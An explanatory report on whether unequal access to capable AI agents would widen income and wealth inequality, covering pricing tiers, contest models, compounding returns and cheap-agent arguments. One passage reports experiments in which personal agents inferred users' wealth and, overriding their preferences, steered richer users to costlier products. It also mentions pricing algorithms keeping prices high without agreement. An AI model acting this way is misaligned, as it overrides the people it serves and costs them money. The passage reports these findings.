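# Whether unequal access to capable AI agents would widen economic inequality

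## What unequal access means and how inequality is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal for someone through many steps, such as searching, negotiating, filing or buying, with little supervision. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Large technology companies brought personal agents to the general public in 2026. Wealthier people and firms can pay for more and better agents, which raises the question of whether gaps in income and wealth would widen.

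Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Agentic Inequality*, a paper they posted in October 2025. In their August 2026 revision (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), they use "agentic inequality" for gaps in power and outcomes that arise when some people can use AI agents and others cannot, or when some have more or better agents than others. One of the four researchers works for Google DeepMind, which builds agents, and the others come from Oxford and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

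### What an agent does for its principal

A chatbot answers questions and drafts text, and its user does the rest. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email to explain how an agent differs. A chatbot can help with the wording, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what its user would want to say and send the reply. Muse, the agent in that story, can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. OpenAI's rival assistant, called a Dot, has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user buys it. The Dot notices the sale, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

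That $300 comes out of the store's revenue, so money has moved from one side of a deal to the other without anyone making anything new. The store may soon have an agent of its own. Much of what follows depends on how much of agents' work consists of transfers like this one.

The word "agent" covers a wide range of systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades them on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change in the world), the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and generality. Its autonomy scale has six levels, from a system that can act only as its principal dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Efficacy is perhaps the property that matters most for economic outcomes. The paper contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars.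 The same model could power both, depending on the tools its developer connects to it.

Principals are often firms. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) sorts 30 deployed systems into three groups. The largest group is 13 platforms that automate business tasks. Another 12 systems are chat applications with tools, and 5 work mainly through a browser.

### How companies sell access

Free access to AI does not always include an agent. By August 2026 anyone could send ChatGPT unlimited text messages for free, according to Bonifacic's *ChatGPT* (2026). But neither the free plan nor the low-cost Go plan includes a Dot, OpenAI's work-focused agent, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). Meta gives away its agent, Muse, and plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Meta would then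 earn more when users' agents buy something than when they decide against it, which may not be what users want.

ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, now includes a Dot, as Levytam reported in *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan* (2026). OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists more expensive plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The usage allowance increases with each plan, and only the $500 plan includes the fastest version of the model.

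Developers and many firms instead pay by the token, the unit of text by which providers measure AI usage. An agent reads and writes text at every step, so a long job uses far more tokens than a chat. Sharp and colleagues observe that harder tasks tend to need more tokens and that more capable models tend to cost more per token. These effects multiply, so a job that takes ten times the tokens at five times the price per token costs fifty times as much.

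Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. No provider can then cut users off or raise the price. Users are instead limited by their hardware, engineering skill and experience of putting such systems to work, and richer users have more of all three.

### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues break agentic inequality into three dimensions. One of them, availability, is whether someone can use even one agent, and it has two layers. Structural availability is whether an agent is on the market where the person lives, whether the law permits it and whether the infrastructure to run it exists. Accessibility is whether the person can use it in practice, given its price, languages and design and their own digital literacy. OpenAI extended Dots to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area only in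 December 2026, so before then even a Londoner who could afford a Dot couldn't get one. Now that Dots are on sale there, access depends on price. The $500-a-month plan would take a fifth of a $30,000 annual income but a fiftieth of a $300,000 one.

To work as an agent, a model also needs scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it memory, tools and a way to carry out plans. Sharp and colleagues find that good scaffolding is concentrated among a few providers. Some people who could use an agent choose not to for ethical or practical reasons, so differences in use don't always reflect differences in availability.

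Quality has five components:

- core intelligence, which takes in the agent's knowledge of the world and its ability to reason, plan and solve problems;
- operational speed and throughput, which depend on the computing power behind it;
- reliability, or how consistently it performs from one task to the next;
- tool use, its ability to work with outside systems such as databases, live data feeds and other companies' software;
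- disposition, its behavioural tendencies. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.

A gap can close on one of these and stay open on another. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because core intelligence determines which difficult and valuable tasks an agent can perform, and an agent without tools can only advise. Tool use also depends on parties other than the principal and the developer. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe how websites block or slow down agents, often without telling anyone. They interpret a preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal case in California, as a step towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's. If courts settle on that rule, online shops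 could shut out even a highly capable agent sent to bargain there.

Quantity is the number of agents a principal can run. A principal with many agents can try several routes to a goal at once instead of one after another, and the research that Sharp and colleagues review found larger gains from extra agents on harder tasks. Several modest agents can sometimes beat one superior agent, which might seem to help people on small budgets. But when the agents are much alike, their outputs overlap, and the returns to adding more can fall off sharply. The gains hold up better when the agents differ in their models, prompts or tools and someone coordinates them well. A thousand copies of one agent may therefore be much less than a thousand times as useful as one, and it's an open question how much advantage people can gain by paying for more agents.

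Sharp and colleagues also considered dependence, or how far people come to rely on agents for things they used to do themselves. They think it makes their three dimensions matter more, rather than being a fourth, since people with few alternatives will probably rely on their agents most and suffer most when the service is poor or stops.

### Why agents might differ from earlier digital divides

Researchers have for decades studied the "digital divide", the gap between people with and without computers and the internet. Sharp and colleagues give two reasons to think that agents are a different case. The first is delegation at scale. A computer makes its owner more productive, but only during the hours the owner spends using it, whereas someone who runs many agents is closer to the manager of a workforce. The second is direct competition between agents. A neighbour's faster laptop doesn't make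 anyone else worse off, but when two agents bargain over the price of a flat, the better agent gets its side a better deal at the other side's expense. Economists call this a contest, meaning that one side's gain depends on doing better than the other.

Both reasons are persuasive when agents are compared with laptops and broadband, but less so as evidence that the inequality itself is new. Rich people have long had delegates who act for them and compete with other people's delegates. Pattison and colleagues list lawyers, consultants, brokers and personal assistants as help that mainly the wealthy can get today. Agents change how much a delegate costs and how many delegates one person can direct. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether societies that already tolerate very unequal access to lawyers and financial advisers should hold agents to a stricter standard. They also acknowledge that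 automated negotiation and delegation at scale remain largely unmeasured. Their paper defines terms and describes mechanisms, but estimates of the size of the effects have to come from other sources.

### Relative and absolute gaps

A claim that agents widen inequality needs to specify the kind of inequality, such as inequality of income or wealth. Income is what a person receives over a period, such as a year's wages, interest and profits, while wealth is what a person owns at a given moment, minus debts. Wealth is distributed far more unequally than income.

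The easiest measure to read is a top share, which is the part of all income or wealth that goes to the richest 1% or 10%. In the United States, the top 1% of adults received 20.7% of national income before tax in 2024, about $2 million each, according to estimates in Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality*. The Gini coefficient summarizes incomes across the whole population in a single number, from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it. It equals the average difference between the incomes of two people drawn at random, divided by twice the average income.

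Suppose a society has ten people, nine with an income of $30,000 each and one with $300,000. The table shows what happens to each measure if all incomes rise by 10%, and if everyone gains $3,000 instead.

| | At the start | All incomes rise 10% | Everyone gains $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | $30,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Higher income | $300,000 | $330,000 | $303,000 |
| Ratio | 10 | 10 | 9.2 |
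| Difference | $270,000 | $297,000 | $270,000 |
| Share of the top tenth | 52.6% | 52.6% | 50.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.405 |

The relative gap between two incomes is their ratio, and the absolute gap is the difference in money. Top income shares and the Gini coefficient are relative measures. If an agent raised everyone's income by 10%, these measures would not change, but a $270,000 gap between two people would grow by $27,000. If an agent instead recovered the same sum for everyone, for example in refunds and overcharges, the relative gap would shrink and the absolute gap would stay the same.

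Globally, the ratio between rich and poor incomes has fallen while the dollar gap has grown. Our World in Data reports that between 1990 and 2026 the income threshold for the world's richest tenth rose from about $37 a day to $55, while the threshold for the poorest tenth rose by only about $1.80. The increase at the top was ten times as large in dollars, but it amounted to a gain of about half, while the threshold at the bottom more than doubled. A prediction that agents will "narrow the gap" could likewise be right about the ratio and wrong about the dollars.

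### Access, skill and ownership

Arguments about AI and inequality often conflate who has access to agents, who can use them well, and who owns the companies and machines behind them. Two shopkeepers might pay $20 a month for the same agent. One only asks it to get a better deal on card fees, while the other also gives it last year's statements, two rival quotes and the highest price she would accept. They have the same access, but the second will probably save more. The skill of instructing an agent so that it pursues what its user wants is called machine fluency. Sharp and colleagues expect technical know-how to matter less as people come to delegate in plain language, but knowing one's own business may matter as much as ever.

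A third person has never used an agent but owns shares in the company that sells this one, so she gains from both subscriptions. She may gain again if she owns part of a firm that uses agents for work it used to pay staff to do, because income then moves from labour (people who earn wages) to capital (people who own assets).

These gaps can move in different directions. Falling prices would close the gap in access, but they could also enrich the owners by bringing in millions of new customers, unless competition eliminated the profits. Our World in Data explains that household surveys undercount income from investments and businesses, so they would miss some of the owners' gains. The World Inequality Database, the source of the 20.7% figure above, includes even companies' retained profits in their owners' income. A study that relied on surveys alone might find that agents had little effect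 on inequality even as shareholders grew much richer.

People have proposed four answers to the main question. Some expect the gaps to widen, because those with more money can buy better agents and more of them, and will win more often when agents compete. Others expect agents to become so cheap that the gaps narrow, as ordinary people get help that only the wealthy can pay for now. A third view is that the outcome depends on whether government guarantees a minimum level of agent access, which Sharp and colleagues discuss as "universal basic agency". Still others think access is the wrong thing to focus on, because the largest gains will go to the owners of capital.

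## The case that better agents for the rich widen the gap

In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that lower prices alone won't close the emerging gap, which he describes as one in access to intelligence itself. His warning challenges the expectation that the gap in access to agents will close by itself because technology usually reaches more people as it gets cheaper.

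Simple arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose a household spends $20 a month on tokens and a firm spends $20,000. If the price of tokens falls by 90%, both can buy ten times as many, and the firm can still buy a thousand times as many as the household. But the household is much better off than it was. The ratio hurts it only if the firm can use its extra tokens to gain at the household's expense.

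Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, warns in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026) of a country where the people with the biggest AI budgets get the most justice, opportunity and political say. He imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer uses it to deny her claim, and her largest competitor uses it to lower costs and undercut her prices. Maria has only a smartphone and a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Frazier would give her a monthly allowance of tokens at public expense.

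The landlord and the insurer gain what Maria loses. The competitor hurts her too, but its customers get cheaper food, so the gains may exceed her loss. The free version of ChatGPT no longer had such a limit by then, but Maria would need an agent to pursue her insurer while she runs a kitchen. Frazier's only figure for the effect of having a lawyer, a 35-point drop in the chance of removal, is for immigration cases, not evictions.

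Sharp and colleagues are more cautious. They expect most people to have a basic agent while inequality persists in the most valuable uses, and they think wide access could also reduce existing disadvantages. The pessimistic case requires differences in agents to lead to differences in money. The four main ways this could happen are through stakes, contests, compounding and quantity.

### Stakes

A subscription costs the same whatever its owner has at stake, while the benefit grows with the stakes. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent on a $200-a-month plan adds half a percentage point to the annual return on its principal's investments. The plan costs $2,400 a year. On assets of W dollars the agent earns an extra 0.005 × W, so it pays for itself only if W is more than $2,400 / 0.005, or $480,000. The same invented figures give these results for other fortunes:

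| Assets | Extra return per year | After the agent's cost | As a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $250 | −$2,150 | −4.3% |
| $480,000 | $2,400 | $0 | 0% |
| $5 million | $25,000 | $22,600 | 0.45% |
| $50 million | $250,000 | $247,600 | 0.50% |

This agent isn't worth the price for someone with $50,000, even if she can easily afford it. So a gap could open between people who all have access to the same product at the same price.

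Economists worked out this logic for financial information long before AI agents existed. Research on a company costs the same whether an investor buys ten shares or ten million. *Wealth, Information Acquisition, and Portfolio Choice* (Peress, 2004) uses these increasing returns to help explain, in a model, why wealthier households put a larger fraction of their wealth into risky assets. *Investor sophistication and capital income inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2019) presents a later model in which inequality in investment income grows as information technology improves. Less sophisticated investors move from risky securities to safer assets, so they presumably miss the higher returns that risky assets tend to pay.

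Whether cheaper agents would narrow the gap may depend on what the agents do. *Financial Technology and the Inequality Gap* (Mihet, 2025) models the cost of taking part in the stock market and the cost of getting information about it. In the model, lowering the cost of taking part reduces inequality in wealth and returns, but lowering the cost of information increases it, because informed traders gain at the expense of everyone else. By this logic, an agent that opens a first investment account for a nurse would narrow the gap, and an agent that researches stocks would widen it, even if both were cheap.

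*FinTech, investor sophistication and financial portfolio choices* (2023) used Bank of Italy household data from 2004 to 2020 and found that the gap in returns between more and less sophisticated investors grew as financial technology improved. The gap shrank only where everyone had access to the technology and a similar capacity to use it. The study measured sophistication by financial literacy, so its result is more about knowledge than wealth. Skill in using AI agents might matter in the same way.

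The stakes mechanism is weakest where people can pool their money. As Mihet pointed out in an earlier version of the same paper, poorer investors can avoid a large fixed cost for data by buying shares in a fund. A thousand savers with $5,000 each have $5 million together, and could share the $2,400 agent for $2.40 a year each. Pooling works well for investment because everyone wants roughly the same thing, but less well for a divorce or a salary negotiation, where the agent has to deal with one person's circumstances.

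The price and quality of the next-best agent matter too. If a $20-a-month plan added the same half-point, the threshold would fall to $48,000. More realistically, the cheap agent might add 0.4 points and the expensive one 0.5. The extra $2,160 a year would then buy only a tenth of a point, which would raise the threshold for the expensive agent to about $2.2 million. Only rich people would buy it, and they would gain little over the cheap one.

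Finally, whether everyone could earn the extra half-point depends on where it comes from. Agents could help any number of people avoid high fund fees, but they couldn't pick better-than-average shares for everyone. Investors as a group earn whatever the market earns, so one can beat the average only if another falls short of it.

### Contests

Contest theory, a branch of economics, has a standard formula for each side's chance of winning. If one side's agent has quality a and the other's has quality b, the first side wins with probability a/(a+b). Economists first developed the formula to study rent-seeking, which means competing for existing wealth instead of creating more. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes it as well suited to market competition and cybersecurity, where rewards are partial and a little more investment brings a little more reward. The fraction can also represent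 the first side's share of a prize, such as the surplus from a deal.

Suppose the agents have qualities 3 and 1, so the stronger side wins 75% of the time. If both agents become ten times better, the qualities are 30 and 10, and the odds are still 75 to 25. Both sides may have paid more, but neither has gained anything from the other. If only the weaker agent improves, from 1 to 2, the odds become 60 to 40. In a dispute over $10,000, that change is worth $1,500 on average to the weaker side.

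This is probably the best argument for Wheeler's claim about prices, because progress that reaches everyone in equal proportion doesn't change the odds. But the formula also has diminishing returns, which favour the side that is behind. One more unit of quality raises the weaker side's chance from 25% to 40%, but the stronger side's only from 75% to 80%.

If both sides can buy quality at the same price, and each spends whatever pays best given what the other spends, the formula implies that they spend in proportion to their stakes, so with equal stakes they'd buy equal agents. The contest mechanism therefore widens the gap only if the sides are unequal in some other way. One side may be short of cash, as when Maria values her lease more than her landlord does but doesn't have the money to defend it. One side may also face the same dispute repeatedly. An insurer that loses a $5,000 claim may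 have to pay many similar ones, so it has reason to spend more on that claim than the claimant does.

The odds also depend on how much a given difference in quality matters. A more general version of the formula raises each quality to a power. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" when this power is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1. With qualities 3 and 1, a power of 2 gives the stronger side a 90% chance of winning. A power of one half still gives it 63%, so even a "poor-rewarding" contest favours the stronger side. At very high powers, even a small lead makes winning almost certain. That may be true of high-speed trading, where the first to act takes the profit, but it isn't true of a small-claims hearing about an obviously unpaid bill.

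The basic formula also leaves out the facts of a small-claims case. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, studies contests in which a side can have some chance of winning however little effort it makes. Each side gets a fixed head start on top of its effort, so scaling up both sides' efforts equally can change the odds, unlike in the basic formula. Suppose the side with the weaker agent has the better case, worth a head start of 3. With agent strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger side scores 3 against 1 + 3 = 4 and wins 43% of the time. If both agents become ten times better, the scores are 30 against 10 + 3 = 13, and the stronger side wins 70% of the time.

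This result is more worrying than the basic formula's. General progress in agents could tip cases towards the side with the better agent, even if the facts and the ratio between the agents stay the same. But the result assumes that the head start from a good case stays fixed as agents improve. If a better agent also makes the truth easier to establish, for example by finding the email that settles the matter, the head start would grow too, and the result might not hold.

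Many negotiations can increase the total value being divided, which the argument so far treats as fixed. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment on multi-party trading in which people could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. Trades that began as AI-assisted proposals produced more joint surplus than trades people proposed themselves, and even the purely manual trades improved when delegates were present. A smaller share of a larger surplus can be worth more, though the surplus may have to grow a lot. Someone whose share falls from half of a $100 surplus to a quarter breaks even only if the surplus reaches $200, while someone whose share falls to 40% needs it to reach $125.

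Pattison and colleagues see some early evidence that when agents differ in capability, the side with the weaker agent suffers predictable losses. Experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal test this with agents that bargain for people. Nobody can tell from the formula what power applies to a real lease or pay negotiation.

### Compounding

An advantage of half a percentage point is small in one year, but it compounds. If two fortunes start equal and one grows at 5.5% a year while the other grows at 5.0%, the first will be (1.055/1.05)^t times as large as the second after t years. After 30 years, it will be about 15% larger. If each started at $1 million, they would end at about $4.98 million and $4.32 million, before the cost of the agent.

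An extra $660,000 is more than many people earn in a decade, but an advantage of half a percentage point in annual returns widens the gap between two investors slowly. It would take about 146 years to double the ratio between their fortunes. An advantage of two points, say 7% against 5%, would double it in about 37 years. Comparing investors also misses part of the gap, because a household with no savings gains nothing from a higher rate of return.

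The process could also speed up if the richer investor spends some of the gains on an even better agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that inequities from unequal access to agents are likely to compound because agents can keep doing high-value work over long periods. Sharp and colleagues make a similar point about social advantages. They think agents could strengthen the "Matthew effect", the tendency of people who start ahead to pull further ahead, by managing a user's professional contacts or improving the education of the user's children.

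The assumption that most needs scrutiny is that the rich investor keeps a better agent for 30 years. If everyone else gets an equally good agent after two years, the early buyer stays about 1% ahead. To reach 15%, the rich investor has to keep buying the newest agent, and each new agent has to keep earning the extra half-point a year. This is plausible, because lasting differences in returns exist and rise with wealth, as *Heterogeneous Returns and Wealth Tax Neutrality* (2026) reports. But taxes, spending and the division of estates among heirs all reduce the resulting wealth gap.

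The extra return also has to reach the agent's user. In 325,000 experiments with 13 models, *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that personal agents inferred how wealthy their users were and changed their recommendations accordingly, without being instructed to. In most cases they overrode the user's preferences and steered wealthier users to more expensive products. These experiments covered consumer purchases, not investments. Still, a more expensive agent may be more capable but no more loyal to its user, and if rich people's agents make them overpay, some of their advantage goes to sellers.

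### Quantity

A human expert has limited hours. A lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year can spend 20 hours on each of a hundred matters, and a client who wants help with a hundred more has to find another lawyer. Someone using an AI agent can instead start another copy and pay only for the tokens it uses.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a market in which agents bid for freelance jobs and a platform matches jobs to agents by price and reputation. Unlike a human freelancer, an agent that can do many jobs at once can accept every job it's competitive for, so the agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share. When every job needed the same skill, the Gini coefficient was 0.70. When there were 64 kinds of job, each with its own reputation score, agents found niches and the coefficient fell to 0.24.

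The simulated agents in that test chose their moves at random, so the concentration came from the market's rules rather than from strategy. The coefficients measure how work was divided among agents and don't directly measure people's incomes. If one firm owned all the leading agents, its share of the work could be larger than any single agent's. Still, the result suggests that large markets for standardized work are prone to concentration.

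For a principal with one task, the benefit of adding agents shrinks fairly quickly. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a much better deal on a mortgage. If n agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n. Ten agents have a 65% chance and fifty have a 99.5% chance, so another fifty would add almost nothing. If the agents are identical copies that search the same places, the chance may stay close to 10% however many there are.

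Having more agents helps more reliably when someone has many tasks. A landlord with a thousand flats can assign an agent to negotiate each rent without any of them duplicating another's work, while a tenant has only one rent to negotiate. Most households have perhaps a few dozen transactions a year that are worth giving to an agent, which limits both what they can gain from more agents and what they lose by having only a few.

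Cost is the other limit. The ride-hailing company Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to Fortune (2026). A vice-president at the chipmaker Nvidia said that computing cost far more than the people on his team. So even large companies can't run as many agents as they want. But they can still spend far more than a household, since Uber's cap for each employee is 75 times the price of the $20 ChatGPT plan.

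The journalist James O'Malley sometimes reached the usage limit on his $20 AI plan and had to wait hours or days to use it again. The $100 plan offered five times the usage for five times the price. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026), he predicts that the intelligence people can apply to a task will increasingly depend on what they can afford. At these prices, the number of agents someone can run would rise in proportion to their budget, but the benefit would rise more slowly unless they also had more tasks to give the agents.

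### Large firms

Large firms tend to have both the tasks and the budget for capable agents, and they may also have proprietary data that individuals lack. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a dominant firm uses such data to build more capable agents, which improve its service and attract more users, who generate more data. A large firm can also run more agents than its rivals to automate its operations and speed up innovation. These two advantages reinforce each other, because more agents serve more customers, whose data improve every agent the firm runs.

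Frazier thinks this race has already begun. He cites an estimate from Microsoft, which sells AI agents to businesses, that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use them, while small shops wait for prices to fall. That figure counts companies that use agents at all, so it doesn't measure how much they gain from them.

The loop works only if a firm's own data improves its agents a lot and smaller rivals have no good substitute. A large insurer's records of millions of claims might meet both conditions. A large bakery's sales records probably wouldn't, because a small bakery can rent the same general-purpose model and lose little without such records. Sharp and colleagues accept that the opposite could happen. If powerful agents become widely available and keep getting cheaper, a start-up could run operations that used to need a large staff, and incumbents would face more competition.

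Concentration among firms can increase inequality among people if higher profits go to shareholders who are already rich, or if customers pay more. Sharp and colleagues note that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above competitive levels without explicit agreement between sellers. If all sellers raised their prices this way, a consumer's own agent would be of limited use, because even the cheapest seller it found would charge more than the competitive price.

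### The rich already have experts

A natural objection is that rich people already have lawyers and brokers, so an AI agent might only replace one kind of expensive help with another. Pattison and colleagues call it an open question whether agentic inequality is more troubling than existing kinds. They also think agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over rich and poor users alike.

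Expert help is expensive enough that even rich people use it sparingly. Nobody hires a $400-an-hour lawyer to recover $300 from an airline, so a millionaire and a bus driver both wait on hold and have roughly the same chance of getting the money. An agent makes it worthwhile to delegate small disputes. The person with the better agent could then have an advantage in thousands of everyday dealings where wealth used to make little difference.

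Under the contest formula, unequal agents can narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor, depending on how unequal their representation was before. If the rich party in a lawsuit has a lawyer of quality 9 and the poor party represents herself at quality 1, the rich party wins 90% of the time. If they instead use agents of quality 12 and 4, the rich party's chance falls to 75%. But in a refund dispute where both parties used to represent themselves at quality 1, the same agents raise the rich party's chance from 50% to 75%.

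So the objection is right about areas where the rich already buy a lot of expertise, such as lawsuits and estate plans, which involve large sums but are rare for most people. The reply is right about areas where hardly anyone buys expertise, such as refunds, rents, bills and job applications. These involve smaller sums but come up much more often, and it isn't obvious which group matters more for inequality overall.

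The best human lawyer can take only a few clients, mostly those who can outbid the rest. But a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, can serve millions of people at once if there is enough computing power. A billionaire can buy more of its time than a teacher can, but often can't buy a better model.

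## The case that cheap agents narrow the gap

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. The same may become true of agents if billionaires can't buy a better model than everyone else. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might one day cost pennies in computing.

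Rich people would pay the low prices too, so the optimistic case also depends on two assumptions. One is that a better agent adds little beyond a certain level of quality, and the other is that people who never had an adviser gain the most from getting one.

### Why agents might become cheap

Human agents often charge a percentage of the deal. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) attributes their high fees to the scarcity of the best people and the rewards needed to get extraordinary effort from them. Neither reason applies to software, which can be copied for almost nothing and works without incentive pay.

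Whether low costs lead to low prices depends on competition. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans expects models to become low-margin infrastructure. He notes that a handful of companies make frontier models with roughly equal abilities, using mostly the same science and training data. None of them yet has a network effect, the advantage a social network gets from becoming more useful as more people join. Competitors can also catch up, as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk did when they both got back onto the model leaderboards within six months. Some tasks already work well on a small, old model, perhaps an open-weight one, that runs on the user's own phone for practically nothing.

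Evans prefers the comparison with mobile data. Traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years and the industry takes in a trillion dollars a year, yet the network operators' share prices have stayed roughly flat. The profits went to companies that built products on top of the networks.

This theory is about who earns the profits, and it doesn't quite establish that agents will be cheap. Evans cites reports that providers keep 40–50% of their revenue after the cost of running the models, before paying to train new ones. If competition eliminated a 50% margin, prices would halve. Any larger fall would have to come from cheaper computing. If the profits go to companies that build products on top of the models, those companies might charge a lot for a good agent even when tokens cost very little.

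Evans acknowledges that the forecast could fail. Making the most advanced chips became so difficult and expensive that the number of manufacturers fell from dozens to one, TSMC, and the same could happen in frontier AI. Governments might also restrict open-weight models. But he argues that no company can dominate unless something changes, whereas commoditization, in which a product becomes cheap and nearly the same from every supplier, only requires current trends to continue as the shortage of computing power eases.

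### When a better agent stops helping

Poorer people could get good results from cheap agents on many tasks, because beyond a certain level of ability, a better agent doesn't improve the result. For example, if a cheap agent can fill in an application for food assistance correctly, a more intelligent agent can't fill it in any more correctly.

Long tasks make the threshold harder to reach. If a claim takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes it with probability p^20. The table compares a cheap agent with an expensive one that makes a tenth as many mistakes, as both improve.

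| Cheap agent, per step | Expensive agent, per step | Cheap agent, whole claim | Expensive agent, whole claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 12% | 82% | 70 points |
| 99% | 99.9% | 82% | 98% | 16 points |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 98% | 99.8% | 2 points |

Here equal progress almost closes the gap, even though the expensive agent is still ten times as reliable, whereas in a contest it can leave the odds unchanged. In the first row, however, where cheap agents are mediocre, the people who depend on them fall far behind, so the optimistic case holds only once cheap agents are already quite good.

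Sharp and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think a good-enough tier may serve most baseline uses where extra quality adds less and less. If returns to quality diminish strongly, Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to compete much as search engines do, with advertising or sales of other products funding free versions. They make an important exception for agents that perform better the more computing power they use, because people may pay a lot for that power in high-stakes transactions.

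### People who never had an adviser

*GPT has become financially literate* (2023) made an early version of this argument, suggesting that free and mostly accurate advice from chatbots could substitute for financial knowledge among people who have little of it. People in the top quarter for financial literacy are nearly six times as likely to invest in the stock market, and the paper treated that difference as an upper limit on what good advice could do. The real effect is probably much smaller, because people who know about investing also tend to have more money to invest.

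Agents may also help through the timing of their advice. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) notes that financial education works best when it reaches people as they make a decision and fits their circumstances. Unlike a school lesson, an agent can give tailored advice while its user is choosing between two credit cards.

Suppose two households start using good agents. One earns $30,000 a year and could gain $2,000 a year from good advice, for example by claiming benefits and moving to a cheaper phone plan. It has no adviser and currently gets only 20% of that. The other earns $1.5 million and could gain $100,000 a year, mostly on tax and investments. Its accountant and lawyer already get it 90% of that.

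| | Lower-income household | Higher-income household |
|---|---|---|
| Income now | $30,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Possible gain from good advice | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Share captured before | 20% | 90% |
| Share captured with an agent | 80% | 97% |
| Extra income | $1,200 | $7,000 |
| Extra income as a share of income | 4% | about 0.5% |

The ratio of the higher income to the lower one falls from 50 to about 48, so the relative gap narrows, but the absolute gap grows by $5,800.

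In this invented example, each household could gain up to one-fifteenth of its income, so the relative gap narrows whenever the poorer household's share of its possible gain rises by more percentage points than the richer one's. The richer household's share can rise by only 10 more points. If it rises by 7, the poorer household's share needs to rise only from 20% to just over 27% for the relative gap to narrow.

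The most doubtful assumption is that the richer household's possible gain stays at $100,000. That is reasonable if agents only do what good human advisers already could. If they also find tax strategies or investments that nobody had time to look for, the possible gain would grow. If the household still captured 97% of it, the possible gain would have to reach about $155,000 for the richer household's income to also rise by 4%.

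The net gain also depends on the agent's price. A $20-a-month plan would cost the poorer household $240 of its $1,200 gain, leaving a gain of 3.2% of income. A $500-a-month plan would cost the richer household $6,000 of its $7,000 gain, so unless the expensive agent performed much better, that household would keep more by buying the cheap one too.

### Profits from inattention

Some of the poorer household's $2,000 is money that firms now make because their customers don't compare, switch, claim or complain. Doing those things involves transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices, negotiating and checking that the other side keeps to the deal. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is collapsing these costs.

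Suppose a phone company overcharges a customer by $40. Complaining would take two hours of her time, which she values at $15 an hour, and she would have a 50% chance of success. She would give up $30 worth of time for an average gain of $20, so she lets it go. If an agent can complain for 50 cents, it's worth trying. And if enough customers have agents, the company may stop overcharging.

Shahidi and colleagues think the more important demand for agents may come from tasks like this, which people wouldn't otherwise have attempted. An agent can also keep trying after repeated failures, because its time costs so little. They think the best case for agents reducing excess profits may be in markets where firms exploit customers' mistakes, such as choosing phone contracts that don't match how they use their phones. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and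 Bae, who found that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints about financial companies.

*Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) uses "overcharge" to mean the extra people pay because sellers manipulate them or make prices hard to compare. Van Loo collects estimates from several American markets. People choosing among a single phone company's plans overpaid by 8% on average, and Medicare patients who chose the wrong plan paid roughly 30% more for prescriptions. By another estimate, eliminating the cost of searching for car insurance would be worth $1,138 a year to each insured driver. Many other overcharges are small. About half of consumer transactions are for less than $25, and Van Loo argues that AI agents make it worthwhile to get help even to save a few dollars on groceries.

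Switching providers is hard partly because customers have to explain their circumstances again. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who stays with her tax preparer because a new one would need to learn her whole financial situation. An agent that already knew her finances could brief a new preparer in seconds. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, think that agents dealing directly with sellers could also make some platforms and their referral fees unnecessary. Platforms that survived by checking sellers or resolving disputes would face stronger competition.

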